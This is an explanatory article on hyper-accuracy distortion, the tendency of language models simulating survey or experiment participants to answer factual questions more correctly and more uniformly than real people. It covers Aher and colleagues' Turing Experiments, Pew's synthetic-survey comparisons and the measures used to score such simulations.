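# Hyper-accuracy distortion: when language models simulate people who know too much

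## How language models stand in for human respondents, and how the match is measured

Some language models show hyper-accuracy distortion, meaning that the people they simulate give the correct answer more often, or more exactly, than real people do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) coined the term in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, after most of their simulated participants gave the exact figure for quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Such accuracy is an error in a system that stands in for voters or pupils, though not in one built to answer questions, and it affects the very questions that people get wrong.

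In silicon sampling, also called social simulation, researchers prompt a language model to respond to a survey or experiment as a particular person would. Each simulated person is a synthetic respondent, and many of them make a synthetic sample. Recruiting a representative human sample is slow and expensive, and many of the people approached never reply. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, define the aim as data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They recommend simulation, for now, for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm.

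### From a persona to a sample

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Software picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To simulate a respondent, researchers usually give the model a description of a person, a stimulus such as a short story, and the questionnaire, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). The description, called the persona prompt, can be as short as a title and a surname. It can also list age, sex, education, income and party, or consist of the full transcript of a two-hour interview.

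Take the Ultimatum Game, one of the experiments that Aher and colleagues simulated. One player proposes a split of $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The prompt describes Mr. Wagner offering Ms. Huang $4 and breaks off where her decision should follow. Only two continuations count, "accept" and "reject". Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.57 and "reject" 0.38, and scatters the remaining 0.05 over other words. Dividing by 0.95, the total on the permitted answers, turns these into 60% and 40%. In general, for a prompt s and permitted answers c₁ to cₖ:

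pᵢ = P(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = P(c₁ | s) + … + P(cₖ | s)

Aher and colleagues call Z the validity rate. They reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1, and only then looked at outcomes, to avoid tuning the wording towards a result they hoped for.

A program randomly draws one answer according to those probabilities, records it as Ms. Huang's and moves on to the next name. The experiment used 500 surnames and two titles to create 1,000 possible players, whom the researchers combined into 10,000 pairs. The pooled answers form a response distribution, the share of the sample that gives each possible answer, which a researcher then compares with the distribution from real people. The researcher can also skip the random draw and average the probabilities, which gives the same result as an endless number of draws.

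### Base models and post-training

Developers make a language model in stages. The first stage yields a base model, a network whose only training is to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text contains people's mistakes along with their knowledge, so a good predictor has to give misconceptions and bad guesses roughly the weight they have in the writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports how close base models come. Its measure, called MAUVE, compares a collection of machine text with a collection of human text, and the score drops if the machine text misses part of the human range. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, on messages from Reddit and from two archives of chatbot conversations. Models trained to follow instructions scored substantially lower. (Matching what people type into a forum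 is, admittedly, a different thing from matching what they would tick on a questionnaire.)

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. They train it on examples of requests and good replies, and often on human verdicts about which of two replies is better. For reasoning models, they also reward worked solutions that end in the correct answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, describe the goal as normatively correct responses, meaning responses that match how people ought to answer or choose. Much of post-training is normative in this sense, whereas a base model's training is descriptive, or concerned with how people do answer or choose. Binz and colleagues point out that most simulation studies nonetheless use post-trained models, because these are easier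 to obtain and prompt.

### When the correct answer is an error

A simulation is judged against what the simulated people would have answered, rather than against an answer key as in ordinary tests of language models. A correct answer is therefore an error whenever the simulated person would have got it wrong. For example, "The old man the boat" is a grammatical English sentence (old people are manning the boat), and a model taking a grammar test should classify it as one. But readers stumble over such sentences and often think they are ungrammatical. Aher and colleagues used a prompt in which Ms. Olson has to judge a sentence of this type, and the model fills in her answer. A model that answered "grammatical" every time would not accurately simulate Ms. Olson and the other participants. The largest model they tried on this task did reproduce the human difficulty, so the procedure itself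 does not force every simulated person to answer correctly.

For a whole sample, the coarsest comparison is the share of correct answers. Suppose that half of a population gets a factual question right, 30% choose a wrong answer and 20% say they don't know. A synthetic sample with 90% right, nobody wrong and 10% unsure is hyper-accurate by 40 percentage points. That figure leaves out what the rest of the sample does, and researchers therefore compare whole response distributions as well. A common measure is total variation distance. One takes the difference between people and model on each answer, drops the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum. In symbols, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines it for two distributions p and q:

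TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For the invented question this gives ½ × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. A distance of 0.40 means that 40 in every 100 synthetic respondents would have to switch answers to bring the sample into line. Two more invented models show what the number can hide:

| | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Surplus of right answers | Total variation distance |
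|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 10% | +40 points | 0.40 |
| Model B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 10% | 60% | 30% | −40 points | 0.40 |

Model B gives the same share of correct answers as people do, but its sample contains no misinformation for a researcher to study. Model C makes far too many errors, yet its total variation distance from the human answers is the same as that of the hyper-accurate Model A. The distance has no sign, so it can't show hyper-accuracy unless it is reported with the share of correct answers. It also depends on how finely the answers are categorized. If 30% of people share one popular misconception and 30% of the synthetic sample hold some other false belief, the distance is 0 when all wrong answers form a single category and 0.30 when each wrong answer has its own.

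Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built a benchmark on this measure from 20 datasets, some of them factual questions that many participants got wrong. Their score compares the model with a know-nothing forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the options:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread))

A perfect match scores 100 and the even spread scores 0. For the invented question, the even spread is only 0.17 from the human answers, so Model A would score about −140. Its answers are nearly always correct, which makes them a far worse forecast of this population than the even spread. The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, which keeps single questions from producing such extremes. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero.

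Such scores depend on how the researcher gets a distribution out of the model. Hu and colleagues took base models' distributions from their word probabilities, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because that method gave those models a much better fit. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put 100 American opinion questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in two ways. Pooling one answer from each of 100 personas gave an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey, while a single request for the percentages gave 0.22. If two models are tested with different methods, the difference between their scores partly reflects the methods.

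Negative log-likelihood scores individual responses rather than pooled shares. The score for each response a person gave is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so it is small when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Suppose half of people answer a two-choice question correctly. A model that gives 98% to the right answer scores −ln 0.98 = 0.02 on each correct response and −ln 0.02 = 3.91 on each incorrect one, for an average of about 1.97. A perfect forecast of 50% each averages 0.69, the lowest possible score here because people disagree. If the model moves from 98% to 99.9%, its average rises to 3.45, while the total variation distance rises only from 0.48 to 0.499. Negative log-likelihood therefore penalizes models especially heavily for leaving almost no room for human error. It doesn't use the answer key either, so a model that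 gave 98% to the wrong answer would also average 1.97.

Binz and colleagues test language models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. A model receives the transcript of one participant's session, and its score on their main measure depends on the probabilities it gives to that participant's responses.

A synthetic sample can match the distribution of human answers on every question and still misrepresent individual respondents. Suppose half the population gets both questions on a two-question quiz right and the other half gets both wrong. If half of a synthetic sample gets only the first question right and the other half gets only the second, the sample matches the population on each question, but every synthetic respondent scores one out of two, which no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match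 the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) makes this argument with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. A generator fitted only to reproduce the answers to each question can produce combinations of answers that no human respondent gave.

A still stricter test is whether a simulation matches particular individuals. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared each of 1,052 American adults with simulations of that person. The study's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, simulations built from demographic details picked the person's own answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the sample's most common answer. The participants themselves repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of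 the time two weeks later, which is a fairer ceiling than 100%. Simulations that drew on an interview and a survey of the same person reached 72.8%, so demographic simulations did poorly in large part because demographic details reveal so little about a person. Binz and colleagues likewise found that adding participants' age, education and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference to how well the model predicted individual responses. On factual questions, a persona prompt might therefore lower a sample's overall accuracy to the human level but still assign the mistakes to the wrong people.

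### Hyper-accuracy and answer collapse

Simulated people may also all give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Researchers easily confuse this answer collapse with hyper-accuracy because a sample that unanimously gives the right answer shows both. On a hypothetical ten-question quiz, half of the real respondents answer each question correctly. The simulated respondents all give the same right answer on five questions and the same wrong answer on the other five. Their average accuracy matches the human average of 50%, but their answers have collapsed on all ten questions.

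In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. They could not analyse six of the studies because nearly every run returned the same answer, an early example of collapse. They called this the "correct answer" effect, using quotation marks because the questions covered matters such as politics and moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. The name is still misleading, because an answer that changes with the order of the options is hardly a sign of too much knowledge. The model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% after the researchers reversed the options. Anthis and colleagues cite a similar case from a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and earns 20 more for picking exactly one below the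 opponent's number. The models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.

Jang and colleagues measured collapse by giving GPT-4o the same persona and the same opinion question 50 times. In 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. The usual procedure relies on the random draw to represent the many people who fit a persona's six demographic attributes but disagree with one another. Identical answers might be realistic for one person, but they don't represent that disagreement. Even a request for a random number between 1 and 100 produced 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the draw, helps little. On some tasks the model favoured its top answer by odds of more than a million to one. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface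 allows a maximum of 2.

Binz and colleagues used the multiple-choice part of their data to check whether post-training only sharpens a model's probabilities or also changes its answers. If it only sharpened the probabilities, the model's top answer would stay the same, and it would guess people's most likely choice as often as the base model does. The post-trained models guessed people's choices less often than their base models did, so their top answers had changed too.

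## The experiment that named the distortion

Aher and colleagues circulated the first version of their study in 2022. It presented a method for finding out which human behaviours a language model can simulate. A February 2023 revision contains the test that exposed hyper-accuracy and gives the distortion its name. The final version, published later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds results for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

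The method differs from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to convince a judge that it is human. A program can do well at that game by imitating one peculiar person, and an early chatbot had some success posing as a 13-year-old troublemaker. Researchers learn little from this about which other people or behaviours a program can imitate.

A Turing Experiment, by contrast, simulates a whole sample of participants in one study, and the researcher compares the results with those from real people. Aher and colleagues call a systematic difference between the simulated and human results a distortion. They distinguish distortion from bias because people and models may have the same biases.

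A Turing Experiment should also be zero-shot, meaning that neither the prompt nor the model's training data includes results from the study being simulated. Otherwise the model might repeat them. The authors acknowledge that OpenAI's models had almost certainly trained on descriptions of the famous experiments, so they wrote new variants of three of their four studies.

### Where the larger models did better

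The paper numbers its eight OpenAI models LM-1 to LM-8, in order of price and advertised capability. LM-1 to LM-3 are the smaller text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001. LM-4 to LM-6 are text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, LM-7 is ChatGPT and LM-8 is GPT-4. The researchers ran the ultimatum, garden-path and Milgram simulations only on LM-1 to LM-5, because OpenAI had not yet released the others.

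In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people usually turn down very unequal splits. Simulations with text-davinci-002 followed the human pattern. Responders almost always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. With the smaller models, the size of the offer made no difference. Simulated responders tended to accept every offer under text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001, and to reject every offer under text-curie-001. Gendered titles also affected the results of text-davinci-002. On average, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Human studies have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but the differences vary between studies, so it is hard to say whether a gap that wide is realistic.

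The garden-path simulation used 24 sentences of the kind that readers stumble over, such as "While Susan wrote the letter that was long and eloquent fell off the table". Each had a control version with a comma after the verb, which removes the confusion. Under text-davinci-002, simulated participants called the confusing versions ungrammatical much more often than the controls, and this model agreed best with human ratings of difficulty. (The comparison is a loose one, because the human figures record how often readers kept a wrong interpretation, not how often they called a sentence ungrammatical.)

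Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment needed a more complex simulation. In the experiment, an experimenter orders the participant to punish a learner's wrong answers with electric shocks that increase in 30 steps to 450 volts. The learner is an actor, who pounds on the wall at 300 volts and stops answering. The researchers had the model write what the participant did at each step, then used another prompt to classify the text as a shock or a refusal. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). Most of those who stopped did so after the pounding began. In a new scenario, where participants submerge a drowsy driver to keep him awake, 75 of 100 again continued to the end.

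The textbook answers to two of these tasks are to accept any positive offer and to classify every garden-path sentence as grammatical. Like people, the best of the five models gave neither answer consistently. Up to that point, as OpenAI's models improved, they had come closer to human behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Why a crowd can be wiser than its members

The fourth experiment concerns the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined estimate to beat most of the individual estimates in it. Francis Galton reported the classic case in 1907, from 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median, or middle guess, was off by 9 pounds, less than 1% of the ox's weight. The interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the guesses, was 74 pounds.

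The effect depends on disagreement. Suppose two people guess the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 °C, at 500 and 800. They are off by 160 and 140 degrees, but the average of their guesses is 650, only 10 degrees out, because one guessed too low and the other too high. For n guesses x₁ to xₙ with mean m, and a true value T, the general relation is:

(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

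The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how much they disagree. In the example this is 22,600 − 22,500 = 100, the square of 10. If everyone gives the same number, the variance is zero and the crowd does no better or worse than any single member. This formula applies to the mean and not the median, but a median can also improve on individual guesses only if they differ.

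Disagreement doesn't guarantee that a crowd's combined answer will be accurate. If most people err in the same direction, their errors don't cancel out.

Aher and colleagues took their human answers from an experiment in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013). That study, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, was about how people revise their opinions after hearing other people's. In the first stage, before hearing anyone else's answers, 52 people with an average age of 27 each used a computer to answer 32 general-knowledge questions as accurately as they could and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They received a flat fee of €8 and learned the correct answers only at the end. The researchers did not tell them that every correct answer was between 100 and 999.

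A few of people's guesses were far above the rest. On most questions the distribution was consistent with a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of the guesses form a bell curve. A few very high guesses can greatly raise the mean of such a distribution, which is a good reason to use the median instead. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. At the highest confidence rating, 80% of estimates were good or very good, but at the next rating down, 39% were bad or very bad.

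### The simulated crowds

Aher and colleagues took five questions from this study and wrote five more. They combined their 500 surnames from the US census with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. to make 1,500 simulated participants. Each prompt introduced a participant, such as Ms. Huang, and stated that she could not consult outside sources and should make her best guess if unsure. It then gave the question and left the model to fill in a whole number. In pilot runs the models tended to write full sentences, so the final prompt specified the format. After that change, 98% of completions from text-davinci-001 and 99% from text-davinci-002 were usable, but only 51% from the smallest model were.

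The table gives the median answer to each of the five questions that have human data, with the interquartile range in brackets. The davinci column shows answers from the largest GPT-3 model without post-training, which serves here as the base model.

| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
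| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Martian year, in Earth days | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

The human crowd's median was within 8% of the truth for bones, the Fahrenheit conversion and the speed of sound, even though individuals disagreed widely. At least a quarter of them must have put the speed of sound at 884 metres per second or more, over two and a half times the true figure. But the median for aluminium was 420 degrees too low, and the median for the Martian year was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth. Many participants presumably started from the one planetary year they knew, and averaging does not remove an error that people share.

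A faithful simulation of this crowd should therefore be wrong about aluminium and Mars, but ChatGPT's crowd was exactly right about both. Someone who used it to pilot a wisdom-of-crowds study would conclude that crowds can be trusted on such questions, and could not discover where the effect fails. They also could not run the second stage of the Berlin study, in which 59 participants saw another person's estimate and decided whether to revise their own. Moussaïd and colleagues found the strongest influence when the two estimates were moderately far apart, but two simulated participants who both answer 660 have no reason to revise.

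An interquartile range of zero means that at least half of the simulated participants gave the same number, though up to a quarter could have guessed lower and up to a quarter higher. Even so, the simulated answers were far from human, because at least half of them were the exact melting point of aluminium, while half of the people in the Berlin sample guessed 240 or less.

The base model, davinci, didn't reproduce the human crowd either. Its guesses about bones, aluminium and Mars varied more than people's, and its median for aluminium was closer to the truth than theirs. Asked to convert 100 °C, its typical participant answered 100. But its simulated participants did disagree on a human scale, which gave their errors some chance of cancelling out, as they nearly did for the speed of sound.

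The weakest models made errors that no human crowd would make. The median answer from text-curie-001 was between 4 and 8 on all ten questions, including the speed of light in metres per second.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

One of the five new questions asked how many chromosomes a dog has. The paper's answer key gives 78, and text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all had a median of 78 and an interquartile range of zero. The answers from text-davinci-002 also collapsed, with an interquartile range of zero, but their median was 38. That number may come from the 38 pairs of chromosomes that dogs have besides the sex chromosomes. By the formula above, such a crowd gains nothing from its size, because its answer and its typical member's answer are both off by 40.

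When asked how many bones an adult human has, text-davinci-002 gave answers with the correct median, 206, but an interquartile range of 180, wider than that of the human answers. Many of the simulated people were therefore wrong even though their median was right, which is roughly what Galton observed.

GPT-4 is a milder example of agreement on an inexact number. Its median for the speed of sound was 340 rather than 343, and for the speed of light it was 300,000,000 metres per second rather than 299,792,458, both with no spread. A figure caption in the paper gives GPT-4 a median of 1.0, after division by the correct answer, on all five questions with human data. For the speed of sound the ratio is 0.99, so the caption is correct only when rounded to one decimal place. A person might well remember the round numbers, but half of a crowd would be very unlikely to answer 340 when people's guesses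 vary so widely.

### The post-training hypothesis

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was responsible, because OpenAI had used it partly to make its models more truthful. A model trained to produce true statements might keep producing them even when the prompt asks what Ms. Huang would guess. To test this, they ran all the davinci models available from OpenAI, presuming that each version had undergone more post-training than the last. The next table, based on their published figures, shows the number of questions out of ten on which each model's median answer was exactly correct and the number on which its interquartile range was zero. It includes ChatGPT and GPT-4 for comparison.

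| Model | Exactly correct medians | Interquartile range of zero |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0 | 0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 6 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 7 | 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |

The counts rose from davinci to text-davinci-003, as the hypothesis predicts, though some individual questions did not follow the trend. On the question about bones, text-davinci-001's answers had no spread, while its successor's varied a great deal. Some of the remaining errors look quite human. When asked for 100 °C in Fahrenheit, text-davinci-001 gave a median answer of 38, which is the result of converting 100 °F to Celsius.

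The step from davinci to text-davinci-001 is the most informative because OpenAI counted both as GPT-3 models. The number of exact medians rose from none to six at that step. OpenAI labelled the next two versions GPT-3.5, so the later steps probably involved changes to the underlying model as well as to the post-training. Size also matters, since the smaller text-curie-001 belonged to the same series of instruction-following models but gave very poor answers. Plausibly, a model must first learn the melting point of aluminium from its training text, and post-training then makes it give that figure for every person it simulates.

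The study could not go further because OpenAI had not published how it trained these models. Aher and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with the hypothesis. Later researchers tested it on models whose training was better documented.

The evidence is also weaker than 1,500 simulated participants per question might suggest. Changing the surname only produces another draw from the same model on the same question, so the independent evidence consists of ten questions, half of which have no human answers for comparison. All ten ask for a fixed number that anyone can look up, and a model may behave differently on questions where there is a popular misconception. The simulated participants have names from the US census, while the human ones took part in a study from Berlin and may have had little practice with Fahrenheit. The researchers also did not rerun the ultimatum, garden-path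 and Milgram simulations on the three models with the most extreme hyper-accuracy, which left open whether those models would still have rejected unfair offers or had trouble with garden-path sentences.

Each persona was only a title and a surname, which reveal almost nothing about what somebody knows, so the model had no specific reason to make Ms. Huang ignorant of metallurgy. It could still have reflected how rarely people in general know such figures, and the instruction to guess if unsure suggested that they might not. But a more informative description might have produced more realistic mistakes.

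Examples from two versions of the paper bear on that possibility. In the February 2023 revision, text-davinci-003 completes a sentence in which nine-year-old Katie has to say what the speed of light is, and Katie gives all nine digits correctly. The published version replaces this example with a story by GPT-4. The researchers asked for a short story about Alice, a five-year-old thinking about travelling to the moon, that included her estimates of the distance and travel time. In the story, Alice has overheard her father say that the moon is about 238,900 miles away, and her parents have told her that the family car does 60 miles an hour. She scribbles, counts on her fingers and toes, and arrives at 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

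Both of her divisions are correct to the nearest whole number. It is believable that she heard the distance from her father, and this detail shows that the model's output can account for what a small child would not know by herself. Nothing similar explains how she can do the arithmetic. These are single completions chosen to illustrate a problem, so they can't establish how often a stated age fails to lower a character's accuracy. But they show why Aher and colleagues worried about applications in education and the arts. A science tutor built on such a model might assume that every pupil already knows the melting point of aluminium.

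## Factual knowledge in synthetic surveys

The simulated people who knew the melting point of aluminium were defined only by a title and a surname. In a larger, more recent test, each synthetic respondent had a detailed profile, and the sample still knew far more than the public does. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares a language model's answers with those of thousands of American adults on nearly 300 survey questions, 13 of which test factual knowledge. Pew has a stake in the outcome because it conducts the kind of survey that synthetic samples might replace. But it published the figures for every knowledge question, so readers can check its conclusions.

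### A digital twin for every respondent

The human answers come from the American Trends Panel, a group of randomly selected adults who represent the US population. The researchers took three surveys that panel members had completed between January and April 2026 and repeated them with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. They simulated 6,700 people from the first survey, 3,398 from the second and 4,981 from the third. Each synthetic respondent was a digital twin with the characteristics of one panel member.

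Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an unusually long persona prompt. It started with the person's age, education, race, gender and party, and went on to income, county of residence, religious attendance, union membership and recent votes. The researchers added 71 of the person's answers to a 2025 survey, such as whether most people can be trusted. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a social scientist and write comments on the profile. For a young city-dweller with a degree who was online almost constantly, it inferred that the person probably saw a wide range of news sources. (A comment like that might itself push the model towards well-informed answers.)

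The model answered one question at a time, and each answer was added to the prompt for the next question to keep a twin's answers consistent with one another. Each twin received the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if the human took the survey in Spanish.

The researchers could instead have asked the model what percentage of Americans would choose each answer. They accept that such estimates are generally more accurate, which fits what Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But an overall percentage can't be broken down by age or party afterwards, and they wanted to see where the simulation went wrong. Their figures therefore measure how well the model simulates individuals, which is harder than estimating an overall percentage.

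The instructions were also meant to prevent hyper-accuracy. According to Pew Research Center, they made clear that a respondent might realistically know nothing about a topic or be wrong about a fact.

### Thirteen questions of fact

People answered the knowledge questions correctly about half the time, and synthetic respondents about 80% of the time. The table shows the percentage of each sample that gave the correct answer, starting with the largest gap.

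| Correct answer | People | Synthetic respondents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52 | 98 | +46 |
| A central focus of NATO is protecting its members' security | 56 | 99 | +43 |
| The Constitution protects the press from government interference | 58 | 98 | +40 |
| NATO's members are mostly in Europe and North America | 58 | 98 | +40 |
| Ukraine is not a member of NATO | 46 | 76 | +30 |
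| The First Amendment protects what news organizations publish | 71 | 98 | +27 |
| The First Amendment protects what ordinary people say | 71 | 98 | +27 |
| European NATO allies have increased defence spending | 34 | 56 | +22 |
| Greenland is a territory of Denmark | 63 | 82 | +19 |
| Social media companies may legally restrict content | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| The government can't force those companies to remove false information | 38 | 50 | +12 |
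| The First Amendment protects what influencers say | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| The Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33 | 30 | −3 |

On six questions, at least 98% of the synthetic sample answered correctly. Human scores on those questions range from 52% to 71%, so some of the facts are better known than others, but the synthetic scores differ by at most one point.

The four smallest gaps, including the one reversal, all concern finer points of speech law, such as whether constitutional rights restrain companies as well as the government. The model's answers do seem to reflect how obscure these points are, since the three questions that people found hardest were also the three hardest for their twins. The larger errors are on facts that sound elementary. Among people, 65% knew that the First Amendment protects influencers and 52% knew that it guarantees freedom of the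 press, while the synthetic sample scored 70% and 98%. A plausible reading is that the model can tell obscure facts from famous ones but greatly underestimates how many adults don't know the famous ones.

The synthetic scores differ from the human ones by 25 points on average. Guessing that half the public knows each answer would give an average error of only 12 points. The synthetic scores are also hard to correct, because the gap varies so much between questions. Subtracting 25 points from every score still leaves an average error of 12 points, which is no better than guessing.

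The thirteen questions are a small, narrow sample of what people might know. Eight are about speech and press law, four about NATO and one about Greenland. The overall gap could well be different for questions about health or personal finance.

### Ignorance without error

When synthetic respondents did not give the correct answer, they almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer, even though the instructions allowed for both ignorance and error.

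The synthetic sample scored slightly lower than people on only one question. 30% of twins correctly said that the Constitution does not protect the press from private companies, compared with 33% of people. If twins rarely gave wrong answers here, as was generally the case, nearly all of the other 70% said they weren't sure. Many of the 67% of people who missed the question presumably believed that the Constitution does offer this protection. A three-point gap in correct answers can therefore hide a very poor match, like that of the invented Model B in the first section, whose sample had the right share of correct answers but no false beliefs.

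Synthetic respondents chose "not sure" much less often on opinion questions than on knowledge questions. Where an opinion question offered that option, they chose it 4% of the time, compared with 16% for people. On the knowledge questions, about 80% of synthetic answers were right and very few were wrong, so roughly a fifth must have been "not sure". The model could therefore choose the option when simulating people who didn't know a fact, but it rarely simulated people who hadn't made up their minds.

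Synthetic respondents may also know too little about recent events. Data centers were a prominent issue in early 2026, and 25% of Americans said they had heard a lot about them, compared with 3% of the synthetic sample. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) links many such errors to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but the synthetic figure was 46% both times. Pew's own polls had last found approval that high in February 2025. Hyper-accuracy thus applies to facts that were well documented before the cutoff.

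### Collapse on questions with no correct answer

The same surveys contain many cases of answer collapse on matters of opinion. Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. In the synthetic sample, 98% said China, 56 points above the real share. Among real Americans, 24% thought both benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% thought the United States benefits more, but these views nearly disappeared from the synthetic sample. On another question, 92% of synthetic respondents said that Iran's influence in the world had stayed the same, compared with 33% of people.

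Altogether, 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no synthetic respondent chose, which never happened in the human surveys. On abortion, 62% of the synthetic sample favoured legality in all or most cases, close to the 60% of people who did. But no synthetic respondent wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, compared with 11% of Americans.

A score of 98% for the First Amendment may have the same cause as a score of 98% for China. The model may exaggerate whichever answer is most popular, and on knowledge questions that answer happens to be correct. Only questions with an unpopular correct answer can show whether the model favours correct answers instead. On four of the 13 questions, fewer than half of people were right, and on three of those four the synthetic sample had more correct answers, by 12 to 30 points. This suggests that the model does favour correct answers,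 but it isn't conclusive, because an answer that 46% of people give may still be the most common one.

The distinction also affects how a researcher can detect the problem. One check on a synthetic sample is to run the survey again on a different model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports such a comparison for the January survey, in which the average error was 11.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. The models made different mistakes. GPT-5.1 had 100% of Americans dissatisfied with the state of the country, where the true figure was 69% and Opus 4.6 gave 70%. On whether most big issues have clear solutions, GPT-5.1 was within a point of the real 56%, and Opus 4.6 gave 25%. A researcher who saw disagreements this large could tell that something was wrong. Hyper-accuracy is much harder to detect this way, because capable models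 tend to know the same facts, such as the number of bones in an adult human.

### A question about compound interest

Suppose you put €2,000 into a savings account that earns 10% interest a year. How much will you have after two years? The first year's interest brings the balance to €2,200 and the second year's to €2,420. A common mistake is to add €200 twice and answer €2,400.

The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) asks people aged 50 and over this question. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated the answers of 1,100 participants from France, Germany and Spain. The survey's privacy rules kept them from sending the data to the large commercial models, so they ran Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model, on their own machines. They simulated each participant twice, with different persona prompts. One prompt contained seven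 demographic facts (country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status). The other contained about 175 of the person's survey answers, including those seven facts.

Given only demographics, nearly every synthetic respondent gave the correct answer, €2,420. The total variation distance from the human answers was 0.58. When a whole sample gives one answer, that distance equals the share of people who gave a different one, so only about 42% of the real participants can have been right. A small model can be as hyper-accurate as a large one on a question it can answer correctly.

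With the 175 answers, the distance fell to 0.37. Some synthetic respondents now made the simple-interest mistake, but the sample still lacked the "don't know" answers and the stranger errors of the real one. A distance of 0.37 also limits how many can have been right. The surplus of correct answers can't exceed the total variation distance, so the share was at most about 79%. The researchers had removed only the target question from each profile and left related questions in, which should have made the task easier. (Richer profiles as a remedy come up again later, along with other methods.)

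Garzón and colleagues also fitted a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to other participants' answers to the same question, and it reached a distance of 0.23. This factual question was the only one of five on which the random forest came closer to the human distribution than the language model did. On the other four, which covered retirement expectations, plans and attitudes to risk, the simulated respondents with 175 answers came closer, though on one only barely. The random forest had the advantage of learning from real people's answers to the factual question, mistakes included, while the language model had seen none. But the random forest did worse on the other four questions despite that advantage, which suggests that the language model is particularly weak at predicting mistakes.

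Simulated respondents with full profiles often made mistakes that the real people they represented had not made. On a measure of how well predictions match each individual's answer, where 1 is perfect, the random forest scored 0.42, the full profiles 0.28 and the demographic profiles 0.23.

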